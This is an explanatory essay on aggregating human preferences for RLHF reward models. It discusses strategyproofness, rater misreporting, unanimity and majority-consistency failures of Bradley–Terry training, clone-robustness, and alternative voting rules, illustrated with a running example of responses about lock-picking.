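Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods are not strategyproof. Pessimistic Social Welfare maximises a conservative estimate of the average reward, and MaxMin-RLHF maximises the reward of the worst-off rater. Their example for the first method has two features, which could be detail and caution. Response X scores 0.5 on both, while Y scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on caution. One rater values only detail and the other only caution. X is therefore worth 0.5 to each rater, while Y is worth 0.75 to the first and 0 to the second. If both report honestly, X wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike caution as much as she likes detail, X appears to be worth 0 to her, and Y wins by 0.75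 to 0.5. She gains 0.25 and the other rater loses 0.5. The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF if the second rater values both features equally.

The damage can be much greater. In their worst case for Pessimistic Social Welfare, one response is good for everyone except the first rater. Another is nearly worthless to everyone, though the first rater slightly prefers it. It also scores highly on a third feature that nobody cares about. The first rater pretends to care about that feature as strongly as the model allows, and the method picks the nearly worthless response. This works because the other k − 1 raters' preferences are each only 1/(k − 1) of the maximum strength, so one extreme report can outweigh all of them together. Putting every rater's weights on the same scale would block this example, but not every lie that benefits a rater.

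### The price of strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no strategyproof method (one that gives raters no incentive to lie) can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average reward, where k is the number of raters. With 40 raters, that limit is 2.5%, and collecting more comparisons doesn't raise it.

The proof turns an election into a reward-learning problem with a single prompt, in which each response has its own feature so that the weights can express any ranking. Each rater values their first choice at 1, their second at just under 1 and all others at nearly 0. A strategyproof training method would act as a strategyproof voting rule, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, either one rater is a dictator or at most two responses can ever win.

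Suppose one rater is a dictator, and everyone else ranks the dictator's favourite response last and the dictator's second choice first. Suppose also that the favourite is worth 1 to the dictator and almost nothing to the others, while the second choice is worth about 1 to each of the k raters. Choosing the dictator's favourite then gives the raters about 1/k of the total value they could have had. If only two responses can ever win, the raters may all prefer two others and get almost nothing.

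In the proof for lotteries, each rater has a different favourite, but all share the same second choice. Always choosing that second choice gives every rater a value of nearly 1. A random dictatorship never chooses it and instead picks one rater's favourite, which is worth nothing to the others, so it again achieves about 1/k of the optimum.

This part of the argument wrongly assumes that a strategyproof rule based on one rater must choose that rater's favourite. Tossing a coin between the rater's top two responses is also strategyproof, and it would choose the shared second choice half the time. The bound still holds if each rater ranks many private favourites above the shared response. A strategyproof rule that is based on one rater and treats all responses alike can't give a lower-ranked response a better chance than a higher-ranked one, so the shared response becomes less likely to be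 chosen as the number of responses above it grows.

The bound describes extreme profiles, in which the raters could have agreed on a compromise that was almost perfect for everyone. Random dictatorship performed much better on the real preferences that Wojtowicz and colleagues examined. Developers might therefore accept a strategyproof method despite the bound, but they would have to check how much it worsens the results on preferences like those of their own raters.

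### A median for each feature

To do better than 1/k, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the set of possible policies and accept a small remaining incentive to lie. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, is named after the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), the set of weights under which a rater's choices are most probable. It works as follows:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's comparisons alone.
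2. Surround each estimate with a confidence region that probably contains the rater's reported weights.
3. Pick one vector of weights from each region and take the median separately for every feature. Repeat this for all possible picks to get a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by the lowest reward it would earn under any of those medians.
5. Choose the policy with the best score.

The median protects against misreporting only if developers can set the features independently. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore assume that the average feature values of all possible policies fill a hyperrectangle (a box with any number of dimensions). The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum if its median weight is positive and to its minimum if the weight is negative. With perfect estimates, the method becomes a majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature, so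 exaggerating a preference does not change the policy.

The lock-picking responses show what goes wrong without a box. Suppose the two features are instructions and warnings. The full answer A has only instructions, B has both and the refusal C has neither. Three new raters have these weights:

| Rater | Weight on instructions | Weight on warnings | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
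| First | −2 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Second | −5 | 3 | −5 | −2 | 0 |
| Third | −1 | 4 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Median weights | −2 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

The median weights favour B, although the first two raters prefer C. If the first rater falsely claims a weight of −5 on instructions, the median weight on instructions falls to −5, B's value under the median weights falls to −2, and C wins. The lie works because no response offers warnings without instructions. If one did, the responses would include every combination of warnings and instructions. The method would then choose the added response whether or not the first rater lied, and all three raters would like it best.

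Real responses often don't cover every combination of feature values. For example, no one can write complete lock-picking instructions that carry no risk of helping a burglar. The assumption that every combination is available is even harder to defend when the features are the arbitrary axes of a neural network's embedding.

Even with a box, honesty is only approximately optimal, because the method has to estimate weights from a limited number of noisy choices. If a rater has a weak preference for caution, an estimate might give it the wrong sign, and exaggerating makes that less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, rater i can gain no more than a constant times

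κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ))/n).

The factor κᵢ is larger when the rater's comparisons provide less information about some of the policies that training could produce. The comparisons must cover all of those policies because a lie might lead to any of them. Raters can't change κᵢ, since it depends on which pairs they see and not on their answers. The bound halves when each rater makes four times as many comparisons. But embeddings often have thousands of features, so each rater would have to judge many thousands of pairs before the bound was useful.

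The remaining incentive to exaggerate is fairly harmless. A rater following a dominant strategy never reverses the direction of a preference. A strategy is dominant if it does at least as well as any other, whatever the other raters report. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that their limit on the loss in average reward still holds if raters exaggerate in this way.

That limit has two parts. The first grows with the number of raters and shrinks with the number of comparisons each rater makes. If the number of raters doubles, each must make about four times as many comparisons to keep this part from growing. The second comes from using the median instead of the mean. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, it shrinks as more raters take part, so that with enough data the policy approaches the best one.

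As more raters are added, the median of their weights approaches the mean if the weights are spread symmetrically around it, but not in general. If 60% of raters give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −2, the mean is −0.2, so the best policy on average has as little of the feature as possible. The median is 1 however many raters there are, so a method that uses the median maximises the feature. The size of a preference hardly affects the median, which is why exaggerating doesn't help raters and why the minority with strong feelings loses here.

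### Paying for honest reports

Payments offer another way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because a rater who claims to care more has to pay for the extra influence. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) ask each rater to express their preferences as a probability distribution over the possible answers. The paper assumes that raters want the combined distribution to be close to their own opinion and also care about costs. The mechanism sets these costs so that raters do best by reporting truthfully, and it maximises the raters' total welfare.

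Payment schemes for RLHF often build on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism from auction theory, in which people pay for the harm their reports cause others. Suppose three raters would each pay $2 to get A instead of B, and two would each pay $4 to get B instead. B wins by $8 to $6. Without one of B's supporters, A would have won by $6 to $4, so each of those supporters pays the $2 difference. If one of A's supporters claimed A was worth $5 to them, A would win by $9 to $8. But the other raters' reports favour B by $8 to $4, so the liar would owe $4 for a result worth only $2 to them.

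This mechanism accounts for how strongly raters feel but measures that strength in money, so a rich rater with a mild preference can outbid a poor rater with a strong one. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, object that billing is complicated, and Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications.

As with median voting, raters may not realize that honesty is their best strategy. Bade and Gonczarowski cite evidence from auctions in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is the best strategy whether bids are sealed or the price rises until one bidder is left, but people seem to see this more easily when the price rises. Raters who had to work out charges for thousands of prompts would presumably find it even harder to see that honesty is best.

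*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also lists older methods that pay people for truthful answers when no one can check them. Output-agreement methods pay two people when their answers match. In the lock-picking example, a rater who prefers B to A would match a randomly chosen colleague 40% of the time by being honest and 60% of the time by choosing A. Paying for agreement therefore encourages the minority to hide its preference. Bayesian truth serum is meant to correct this by also asking people to predict the others' answers and rewarding answers that are more common than predicted. These methods can motivate raters who care about their pay, but a rater who cares enough about the chatbot's behaviour may still lie and lose the bonus.

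### Giving accurate raters more weight

Hao and Duan reward accurate raters with more influence. In each round, raters report the probability that one response is better than another, and the platform takes a weighted average of their reports. It later learns from customers' experience which response was preferred. It then multiplies each rater's weight by 1 minus a constant times that rater's average squared error, so inaccurate raters lose influence faster.

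Raters minimise their expected squared error by reporting the probability they believe. A rater who believes the first response has a 70% chance of being preferred expects an error of 0.21 after reporting 0.7, but 0.30 after reporting 1. Hao and Duan prove that truthful reporting maximises a rater's expected weight. They also measure regret, the platform's total error beyond that of the best single rater. With equal weights, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, but with their method it grows only in proportion to √T, so the average regret per round approaches zero.

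The median is strategyproof under single-peaked preferences, but it is not truthful in a game where raters instead want the platform to select their report. These raters gain by guessing where the median will be, so their reports converge on an arbitrary common value.

The proof also assumes that each rater treats their own preference as the probability that customers will agree. Someone who wants warnings but knows that 60% of customers prefer the full answer would keep the most weight by reporting 0.6. The platform learns what raters expect customers to choose, which is useful if there is a single standard to predict but doesn't give raters a say in what that standard should be. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies a version in which the platform asks only one worker in each round. This version still needs later outcomes to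 update the weights.

### Do real raters have the opportunity?

One objection is that paid raters could hardly carry out the lie in the lock-picking example. They don't choose which pairs they see, they rarely know how the developer will combine their answers, and developers often check their answers against those of other raters. The lie also helps A's supporters only when they compare B with C. When A is one of the two responses, they do best by choosing it, which is their honest answer. A rater who sees only B and C would have to guess that A exists and that B is its main rival.

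These obstacles vary between pipelines. InstructGPT's raters ranked several responses at once, so they could see the competing responses. If the 40 or so raters had contributed equally, nine could have exceeded the 20% threshold, provided they had the same aim and knew which false rankings would help. A lone rater would usually have had little effect.

Agreement checks may discourage lying, but they can also penalize honest dissent or encourage raters to imitate the majority. Coyne describes different roles for raters, and what counts as honest depends on the role, since raters who extend the designers' judgment aren't meant to report their own preferences.

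Feedback from the public lacks many of these limits. Users choose their own prompts, decide which answers to rate and can coordinate with others, and some care a great deal about how a chatbot handles political or religious questions. Mishra recommends being open about the aggregation rule, but this would also help people who want to exploit it. An and Du expect raters to act strategically once they understand the rule, so they treat data collection as a problem of designing incentives.

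*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a defence for data from unvetted users. The method shows users responses from two models, one of which is known to be better, and gives less weight to users who often prefer the weaker model's responses. This can reduce the influence of careless users, but it can also penalise someone who sincerely likes the weaker model's style, and it doesn't reveal why a user chose a response. Tournesol instead limits how far one voter can move a video's score, whether or not the voter is honest.

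Research on strategic raters offers much stronger evidence that raters have incentives to lie than that they act on them. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove theorems about idealised raters. Hao and Duan tested their method on real Reddit posts, but they generated both the raters' preferences and the true answers at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues used real preferences, but people had made those choices before the researchers applied any of the rules, so nobody could lie in response to them. For evidence of strategic behaviour, Hao and Duan cite examples from other fields, such as users of rating systems who give extreme scores to move the average and weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain.

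Such behaviour would be hard to detect in existing preference data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that for 18.6% of prompts, removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's judgment of whether content was harmful. The paper attributes unreliable answers to causes that don't require strategy, such as missing opinions and differing interpretations of the question. A false report that C beats B could look like one of these errors, or like the sincere view of someone who prefers a refusal to a lecture. An experiment could separate these explanations by telling a random half of the raters how their answers will be combined, then comparing the two halves' choices.

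## Do the guarantees survive a limited model and a limited sample of responses?

A Bradley–Terry fit that follows Borda count never ranks a response below one that every rater likes less. That guarantee assumes training can set each response's reward freely, but a real reward model computes every reward from features of the text with one shared set of parameters, so that it can score responses no rater has judged.

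Suppose the reward for a lock-picking response is a multiple of a single feature, caution, which is 0 for the full answer A, 1 for the answer with warnings B and 2 for the refusal C. B's reward is then always halfway between the other two, so B can't come first, as it did with free rewards. The best Bradley–Terry fit puts A 0.58 above B and B 0.58 above C. Replacing caution with two features, instructions and warnings, removes the problem. A is then (1, 0), B is (1, 1) and C is (0, 0), and weights of 1.24 and 0.31 reproduce the free rewards exactly.

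Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) prove the general version in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. A linear reward with d features can produce any ranking of up to d + 1 responses, unless their feature vectors happen to be affinely dependent. Preference datasets usually contain many more than d + 1 responses.

### Linear social choice

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study a setting they call linear social choice. Each response c has a known list of d features, x_c, and its reward is a weighted sum of them, ⟨θ, x_c⟩. Training chooses only the weights θ. This corresponds to a reward model that uses a language model's embedding as the features and trains only a new last layer. Many developers train the other layers as well, so Ge, Halpern and colleagues treat the linear model as a convenient special case.

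Ge and colleagues also assume that each rater ranks the responses by a weighted sum of the same features. The reward model could therefore reproduce any one rater's ranking, and problems arise only when it combines several raters' rankings. A voting rule can normally return any ranking, but here it must return a feasible one, which is a ranking that some set of weights produces. With two features, at most 90 of the roughly 3.6 million possible rankings of ten responses are feasible.

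Ge and colleagues prove that training with any of the usual convex losses can violate both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. Pairwise majority consistency applies here only if the ranking that agrees with every majority is feasible. The theorem covers the logistic loss of the Bradley–Terry model, the exponential loss and the hinge loss. It excludes losses that are lowest when two rewards are equal, because giving every response the same reward would then be optimal.

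Their proof uses six responses, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, point out that four are enough. In this example, the features are length and use of sources, both measured relative to response Y. Sixty percent of raters give length a weight of 1 and sources a weight of 3. The other 40% give length a weight of −1 and sources a weight of 0, so they care only about length and prefer shorter answers.

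| Response | Length | Sources | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.49 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.33 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y′ | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.002 |

Y′ is slightly shorter and slightly better sourced than Y, and every rater prefers it. But the Bradley–Terry fit gives length a weight of 0.17 and sources a weight of 0.16, so Y′ gets a lower reward than Y. The fit also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the majority's weights produce the majority ranking of W, X, Y′, Y, but the fit ranks Y above Y′.

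The fit gets this pair wrong because the pair hardly affects the loss. Y and Y′ are so similar that any moderate weights give them nearly equal rewards. The other five comparisons involve much larger differences in length or sources, so they largely determine the weights.

An error of 0.002 between two almost identical responses would do no harm by itself, but the same weights apply to every new response. Suppose one new response is 2 units shorter and 1 unit better sourced than another. Every rater prefers the first, yet its reward is about 0.18 lower. If the penalty strength is β = 0.1 and the reference model produces both equally often, the trained policy would give the worse response about six times as often as the better one.

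### One rater and a limit on the weights

Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure with an example of one rater, whose weights are (ε, 1) for some ε between 0 and 1. The responses are D = (1, 0), E = (0, 0) and F = (−δ, δ), where δ is much smaller than ε/(1 − ε). The rater values D at ε, F at δ(1 − ε) and E at 0, and so ranks them in that order. Training may choose any weight vector of length 1.

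With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, the rater's own weights, scaled to length 1, are about (0.20, 0.98). They rank all three responses correctly, with a total loss of 1.89. The weights (1, 0) wrongly rank F below E, but their loss is lower, at 1.32, because two of the three comparisons involve D and these weights raise D's lead from about 0.2 to 1. The comparison between E and F adds about 0.69 to the loss under either set of weights, because E and F are very close.

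Without the limit on length, training could scale up the rater's own weights until the loss was almost zero. When raters disagree, no explicit limit is needed, because a large reward gap on a disputed pair adds a lot of loss for the raters who preferred the lower-scored response. The best weights therefore stay moderate. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a finite budget that goes mostly to the kinds of difference that appear often or are large.

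### Larger models

A more flexible reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the raters linear but let the reward be any polynomial of the features up to a fixed degree. They prove that for every degree, some set of responses still makes training violate both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency.

Hollender and Kraiczy construct an example with three raters and two qualities, x and y. Two raters care only about getting more x, and the third cares only about getting more y. Among the sampled responses, those with more x have so much less y that the majority's preference for x looks like a preference for less y. The reward −x − y therefore predicts the raters' choices as well as freely chosen rewards would. Hollender and Kraiczy then add a response with slightly more of both qualities than an existing one. All three raters prefer the new response,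 but the best-fitting polynomial stays close to −x − y and gives it a lower reward.

A similar theorem holds for small neural networks, though only for unanimity. It covers networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more, provided the size of the parameters is suitably limited.

The number of responses in these constructions grows with the model. For polynomials, the construction uses 4 responses at degree 1 and 112 at degree 10. For networks, it uses 27 at width 2 and 1,683 at width 10. A larger model can therefore help with a given dataset, even though each fixed model fails on some dataset. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deep networks and transformers on top of frozen features. They placed the responses deliberately to make the models fail, so the theorems don't show how often ordinary data would cause such failures.

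### Written principles as the voters

Halpern and colleagues argue that violations of unanimity matter even though large groups of raters rarely agree unanimously. Unanimous agreement, they argue, is the strongest evidence raters can give, and every standard voting rule respects it.

Hollender and Kraiczy give a more practical reason by treating each written principle, instead of each rater, as a voter. Some developers train on comparisons that follow such principles. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, an AI model judges which of two responses better follows a principle from a list. If the principles are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, there are only three voters, and they will often agree. If unanimity is violated, a response can be less helpful, less honest and more harmful than another and still get a higher reward.

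The assumption that voters are linear is also easier to defend when the voters are principles rather than people. It requires each principle to correspond to a direction in the model's features, and Hollender and Kraiczy cite the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that language models represent some high-level concepts as directions. It is harder to believe that a person's whole taste in responses is a weighted sum of those features. But real principles may not be linear either, and Hollender and Kraiczy call the assumption a simplification.

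### Choosing which responses to compare

A developer can choose which responses raters compare, whereas voters' preferences in an election are given. Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether a better choice of responses would restore the unanimity guarantee without changing the loss.

They describe each comparison by the difference between the two responses' features. The direction of that difference determines which raters prefer which response, and its length affects how much the comparison can influence the loss. In their ideal dataset, comparisons cover every direction equally and all have the same length. They prove that training on this dataset respects unanimity for every pair of responses, including pairs outside the data. The proof requires at least two raters with different directions, and a loss that is convex, never decreases as the error grows, has a lower bound and has a positive slope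 at zero. The logistic loss meets the conditions on the loss.

The proof uses the symmetry of the data. For weights of a given length, each rater's loss depends only on the angle between the fitted weights and the rater's own, and it falls as that angle shrinks. If the fitted weights got a unanimous preference wrong, turning them towards the direction that everyone prefers would shrink their angle to every rater's weights. This would lower the total loss, so the fitted weights can't have been optimal.

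A short calculation shows that, with the logistic loss, the fitted weights point in the direction of the average of the raters' weights, after each rater's weights are scaled to length 1. In the example with length and sources, that average is about (−0.21, 0.57). The model gives higher scores to shorter and better-sourced responses, so it ranks Y′ above Y.

Pairwise majority consistency still fails. The 60% in that example share one set of weights, so they decide every pairwise majority, and the condition requires the direction of their weights rather than the average. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the condition is desirable. If two groups have different weights, it makes the result jump from one group's weights to the other's as soon as the larger group drops below half, whereas the average shifts gradually.

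Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can also fail if directions are uniform but comparisons are longer in some directions than in others. Developers can fix this for a linear model by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. Covering all directions equally is harder and may require new comparisons, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many. With hundreds of features, many directions may not correspond to any difference between two texts that a person could write.

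### A voting rule for feasible rankings

Ge and colleagues look for a different aggregation rule, first trying a loss that depends only on which response the majority prefers in each pair. This loss satisfies pairwise majority consistency but can violate unanimity, as can every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority. If no feasible ranking agrees with all the majorities, such a rule must reverse at least one of them. Since it treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one, it may reverse a pair on which everyone agrees.

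Their solution is called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, which is another name for unanimity. The Copeland score of a response is the number of others that a majority prefers it to. The rule fills the ranking from the top:

1. List all unanimous preferences, which the final ranking must respect.
2. Put first the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some feasible ranking puts first.
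3. Keep that choice fixed and fill second place in the same way, then continue down the list.

The rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It also puts a response first if most raters do, and moving the winner up in a rater's ranking never makes it lose. In the lock-picking example with two features, the rule returns the ranking A, B, C, which puts the full answer first.

Ensuring unanimity takes a separate step because rules that normally respect it can violate it when restricted to feasible rankings. The Kemeny rule, for example, chooses the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the raters. Ge and colleagues show that the feasible ranking with the fewest disagreements can still contradict a preference that all the raters share.

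Their rule takes a lot of computation on large datasets. At each position, it may have to solve a small optimisation problem, called a linear program, for every response not yet placed. For 2,000 responses, this could mean about two million linear programs. The rule also needs the majority's preference on every pair and a list of all unanimous pairs. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these from samples, or fitting weights to each rater's comparisons to infer a full ranking. Estimating from samples is difficult when most pairs have only one rater, as InstructGPT's did, and no sample can prove that a whole population is unanimous.

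The rule also doesn't determine the sizes of the rewards. On the lock-picking question, the weights (10, −1) give rewards of 10, 9 and 0, and the weights (10, −9) give 10, 1 and 0. Both produce the ranking A, B, C, but they can lead to very different policies. Ge and colleagues present their work as theoretical and don't claim that the rule would outperform existing training.

### Fewer violations at lower cost

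Nasipuri and colleagues propose a method that needs only one linear program. They also drop the assumption that each rater's ranking is feasible, without which Ge and colleagues' rule may find no ranking at all. (They note in passing that Ge and colleagues' published proof about convex losses contains an incorrect set of weights, which can be corrected without affecting the theorem.)

Their method adds a separate correction to each response's linear reward. It minimizes the total correction needed to put every unanimous pair and every majority pair in the right order. If the majorities form cycles, it first drops enough majority pairs to break the cycles, but never a unanimous pair.

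Developers can use only the linear part to score new responses, because those responses have no corrections. The weights that minimise the corrections aren't always the best ones for this. In one example, a single rater ranks four responses described by one feature. Using the linear part alone, the weight that minimises the corrections gets four of the six pairs wrong, while a weight with the opposite sign gets only two wrong. The final version of the method therefore also penalises the linear part when it puts two responses in the wrong order or scores them too close together.

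Nasipuri and colleagues tested the method on simulated rankings, where it reversed fewer majority and unanimous preferences than a linear Bradley–Terry model. They then used data that Google DeepMind had collected for the Habermas Machine, a system that helps groups find common ground. In each of 2,710 votes, five people had ranked four statements written by a language model. For each trial, Nasipuri and colleagues sampled 500 votes, which gave them 2,000 statements, and represented each statement by 768 features:

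| Preferences that the linear reward reverses | Bradley–Terry | New method |
|---|---|---|
| All majority and unanimous pairs | 17.5% | 1.4% |
| Unanimous pairs | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Other majority pairs | 22.7% | 1.7% |

The new method took about 12 minutes and the Bradley–Terry fit about 50.

These results are less impressive than they look. Nasipuri and colleagues don't describe testing the models on votes left out of the fit. The 500 votes involve 1,500 independent differences in reward, three for each set of four statements, and a model with 768 weights has a lot of room to match them. The comparison also favours the new method because that method directly targets majority preferences, which Bradley–Terry training isn't guaranteed to follow even when the rewards can be set freely. They also stopped the Bradley–Terry fit after at most 100 steps, so it may not have reached its best weights.

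The advantage on unanimous pairs also disappears in some of their other experiments. They repeated the test in eight settings, with 25 to 500 features. The new method made fewer errors overall in all eight, but Bradley–Terry reversed fewer unanimous preferences in five. With 500 features, for example, Bradley–Terry reversed 3.3% of them, against 5.1% for the new method.

### Uneven numbers of comparisons

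Even if a reward model can score each response freely, its ranking depends on how many comparisons developers collect for each pair. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia studied this case in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020). According to Ge and colleagues, they found that Bradley–Terry training respects unanimity but can violate pairwise majority consistency, in examples that rely on comparing some pairs more often than others.

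The lock-picking question shows the effect if the group that wants the full answer grows from 60% to 70%. When each pair is compared equally often, A wins 70% of its comparisons and B wins 65%, so the rewards follow the majority ranking A, B, C. If developers collect twice as many comparisons for each pair that includes the refusal C, A still wins 70%, but B wins about 77% because it always beats C, so B gets the highest reward. B overtakes A once each pair with C has more than a third more comparisons than the pair A and B.

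Uneven numbers of comparisons can also favour the majority. In the original 60–40 profile, A overtakes B if raters compare those two more than twice as often as they compare either with C.

### Near-copies

A language model can create the same imbalance without any decision by the developers. If it produces a paraphrase of the refusal, and raters compare all four responses equally often, A and B are each compared with a refusal twice as often as before. In the 70–30 profile, this moves B ahead of A.

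Halpern and colleagues expect near-copies to be common because language models tend to produce many versions of a few basic answers. The number of versions of each answer in the data depends on how developers sample and filter responses, not on what raters want. Developers can merge exact copies, but it is harder to decide what to do with near-copies.

Giving B the highest reward in the original lock-picking profile also looks less reasonable if C is a slightly worse paraphrase of B instead of a refusal. Everyone prefers B to the paraphrase, the 60% prefer A to both, and the 40% prefer both to A. These are the same rankings as before, so B still gets the highest reward, although A would lead without the paraphrase. If the minority ranks a refusal above A, that could suggest they object strongly to A, but they would rank a paraphrase of B above A even if their objection were mild.

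In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose a condition that would rule out such effects. As Halpern and colleagues describe it, the condition applies when someone adds a new response very close to an existing one. For any tolerance, however small, if the new response is close enough, the two must get rewards within that tolerance of each other, and no existing response's reward may change by more than the tolerance. Standard Bradley–Terry training fails this condition.

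Their remedy gives each response y a weight w(y), equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to y than to any other sampled response. Training then minimises

−Σ w(y) · w(y′) · p(y, y′) · log σ(r(y) − r(y′)) + (λ/2) · Σ w(y) · r(y)²,

where the first sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses, p(y, y′) is the share of raters who prefer y to y′, and λ sets the strength of the usual penalty on large rewards. A near-copy takes roughly half of its neighbour's weight, so the two together count about as much as the original did alone.

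This works for the paraphrased refusal. If A and B each have a weight of one third and the two refusals have one sixth each, A's weighted win rate is 63% and B's is 60%, counting a response's comparison with itself as half a win. A ranks first again, as it did before the paraphrase was added.

The remedy doesn't work for the paraphrase of B, however. With weights of one half for A and a quarter each for B and its paraphrase, B still leads by 57.5% to 55%. The theorem of Procaccia and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that raters' preferences change gradually as responses change. Under that assumption, two nearly identical responses would split the raters almost evenly, but here everyone prefers B to its paraphrase. If only 85% preferred B, the new weights would put A first, while ordinary training would still choose B. Real raters may well violate the assumption, since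 a single typo could make nearly everyone choose the other version.

The weights also depend on how developers measure the distance between responses. Halpern and colleagues note that under the remedy, developers no longer have to find duplicates but must decide when two responses count as close. In the 70–30 profile without any paraphrases, A stays first if the three responses are counted as equally distinct. A measure based mainly on the instructions would class A and B as near-copies, because both explain how to pick the lock. If A and B then received a quarter of the weight each and the refusal received half, B would win by 70% to 65%.

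## What would an explicit voting rule choose instead?

The weights that Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang propose reduce one weakness of Borda count but keep the rule. A developer could also replace it, and most of the well-known alternatives would answer the lock-picking question differently:

- Plurality counts first choices, so the full answer A wins with 60%.
- Instant runoff drops the response with the fewest first choices, passes those raters' votes to their next choice, and repeats until one response has a majority. A has a majority from the start.
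- Approval voting lets raters approve as many responses as they like. If everyone approves their top two, the answer with warnings B gets 100%, A gets 60% and the refusal C gets 40%.
- The Copeland rule counts majority contests won: two for A, one for B and none for C.
- The Kemeny rule looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices. If 100 raters judge all three pairs, the ranking A, B, C contradicts 80 of their 300 choices, and the runner-up, B, A, C, contradicts 100.
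- A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. Since A beats both of the others, the lottery always picks A.

| Rule | Choice | Always picks a Condorcet winner? | Unaffected by exact copies? | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | No | No | Each rater's first choice |
| Instant runoff | A | No | Yes | Each rater's full ranking |
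| Approval | B | No | Yes, if raters judge each response on its own | Which responses each rater accepts |
| Borda | B | No | No | Each response's average win rate |
| Copeland | A | Yes | No | The majority's choice on each pair |
| Kemeny | A | Yes | No | The split on each pair |
| Maximal lottery | A | Yes | Yes | The split on each pair |

Plurality and instant runoff pick the Condorcet winner here, but they can miss a popular compromise. Suppose 40% of raters rank the responses A, B, C, another 35% rank them C, B, A, and the remaining 25% rank them B, A, C. B is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35. But B has the fewest first choices, so it comes last under plurality, and instant runoff eliminates it first. A wins under both rules.

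All seven rules respect unanimity, in that if every rater prefers one response to another, the less preferred response can at best tie. Only approval voting can also avoid the dependence on other responses that Arrow's independence condition (IIA) forbids, because it asks raters for more than a ranking. If raters judge each response against a fixed standard, removing the refusal doesn't change whether they approve A or B. But the result depends on how strict they are. If the minority doesn't approve A, B beats A only if more than a third of A's supporters also approve B.

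The last four rules in the table need only pooled comparisons, which reward-model datasets already contain. Plurality and instant runoff also require a record of which choices came from the same rater. For example, if half the raters rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50 and nobody puts B first. If half instead rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, the pooled comparisons are the same, but B is the first choice of half the raters.

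### Taking a majority vote before training

Developers can apply the Copeland rule without changing the training loss. They collect several judgments on each pair, keep only the majority's choice and fit a Bradley–Terry model as usual. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments use majority votes like this, treating the minority's choices as noise.

After the vote, a response either always or never wins a given pair. Its average win rate, which determines its place in the fitted order, is therefore the share of majority contests it wins. That share is 100% for A, 50% for B and 0% for C. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likens reward-based training in general to finding Copeland winners, but the comparison holds only if developers take the majority vote first.

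The vote discards the size of each majority, so the 60–40 split between A and B looks unanimous. The penalty on large rewards then determines the gaps between scores. A scores about 1.8 above B when the penalty strength λ is 0.1, and about 3.4 above B when λ is 0.01. A 60–40 split considered alone would give a gap of 0.41.

The method also needs enough raters on each pair. Most of a panel of three randomly chosen raters will side with the 60% majority only 65% of the time, and most of a panel of five will do so 68% of the time. Suppose a reward model learns from thousands of prompts like the lock-picking question, with a new panel for each pair. With panels of three, A wins about 65% of its recorded contests and B about 68%, so B still comes first. With panels of five, A leads by 68% to 66%. Even a panel of 25 goes against a 60% majority about 15% of the time.

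### Changing the loss

In *Differential Voting*, An and colleagues keep the individual choices and change the loss. Let Δ be the reward of the response a rater chose minus the reward of the one they rejected. The loss that imitates the Kemeny rule is

σ(−Δ/τ),

where τ controls how smooth it is. When τ is small, a choice adds almost 1 to the loss if the rewards contradict it and almost 0 if they agree with it. The total is therefore close to the number of contradicted choices, which the Kemeny rule minimises. An and colleagues prove that as τ approaches zero, the best rewards produce a Kemeny ranking, or the closest ranking that the reward model can represent. Developers don't need a panel for each pair, because the loss counts individual choices.

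The drawback is that training can get stuck. The Bradley–Terry loss has its steepest gradient on the pairs the model gets most wrong, whereas this loss is nearly flat there. If the model scores the rejected response 5τ above the chosen one, the gradient is about 38 times smaller than if the two rewards were equal.

The loss meant to imitate the Copeland rule is

−tanh[k(σ(Δ/τ) − ½)] + (λ/2)Δ².

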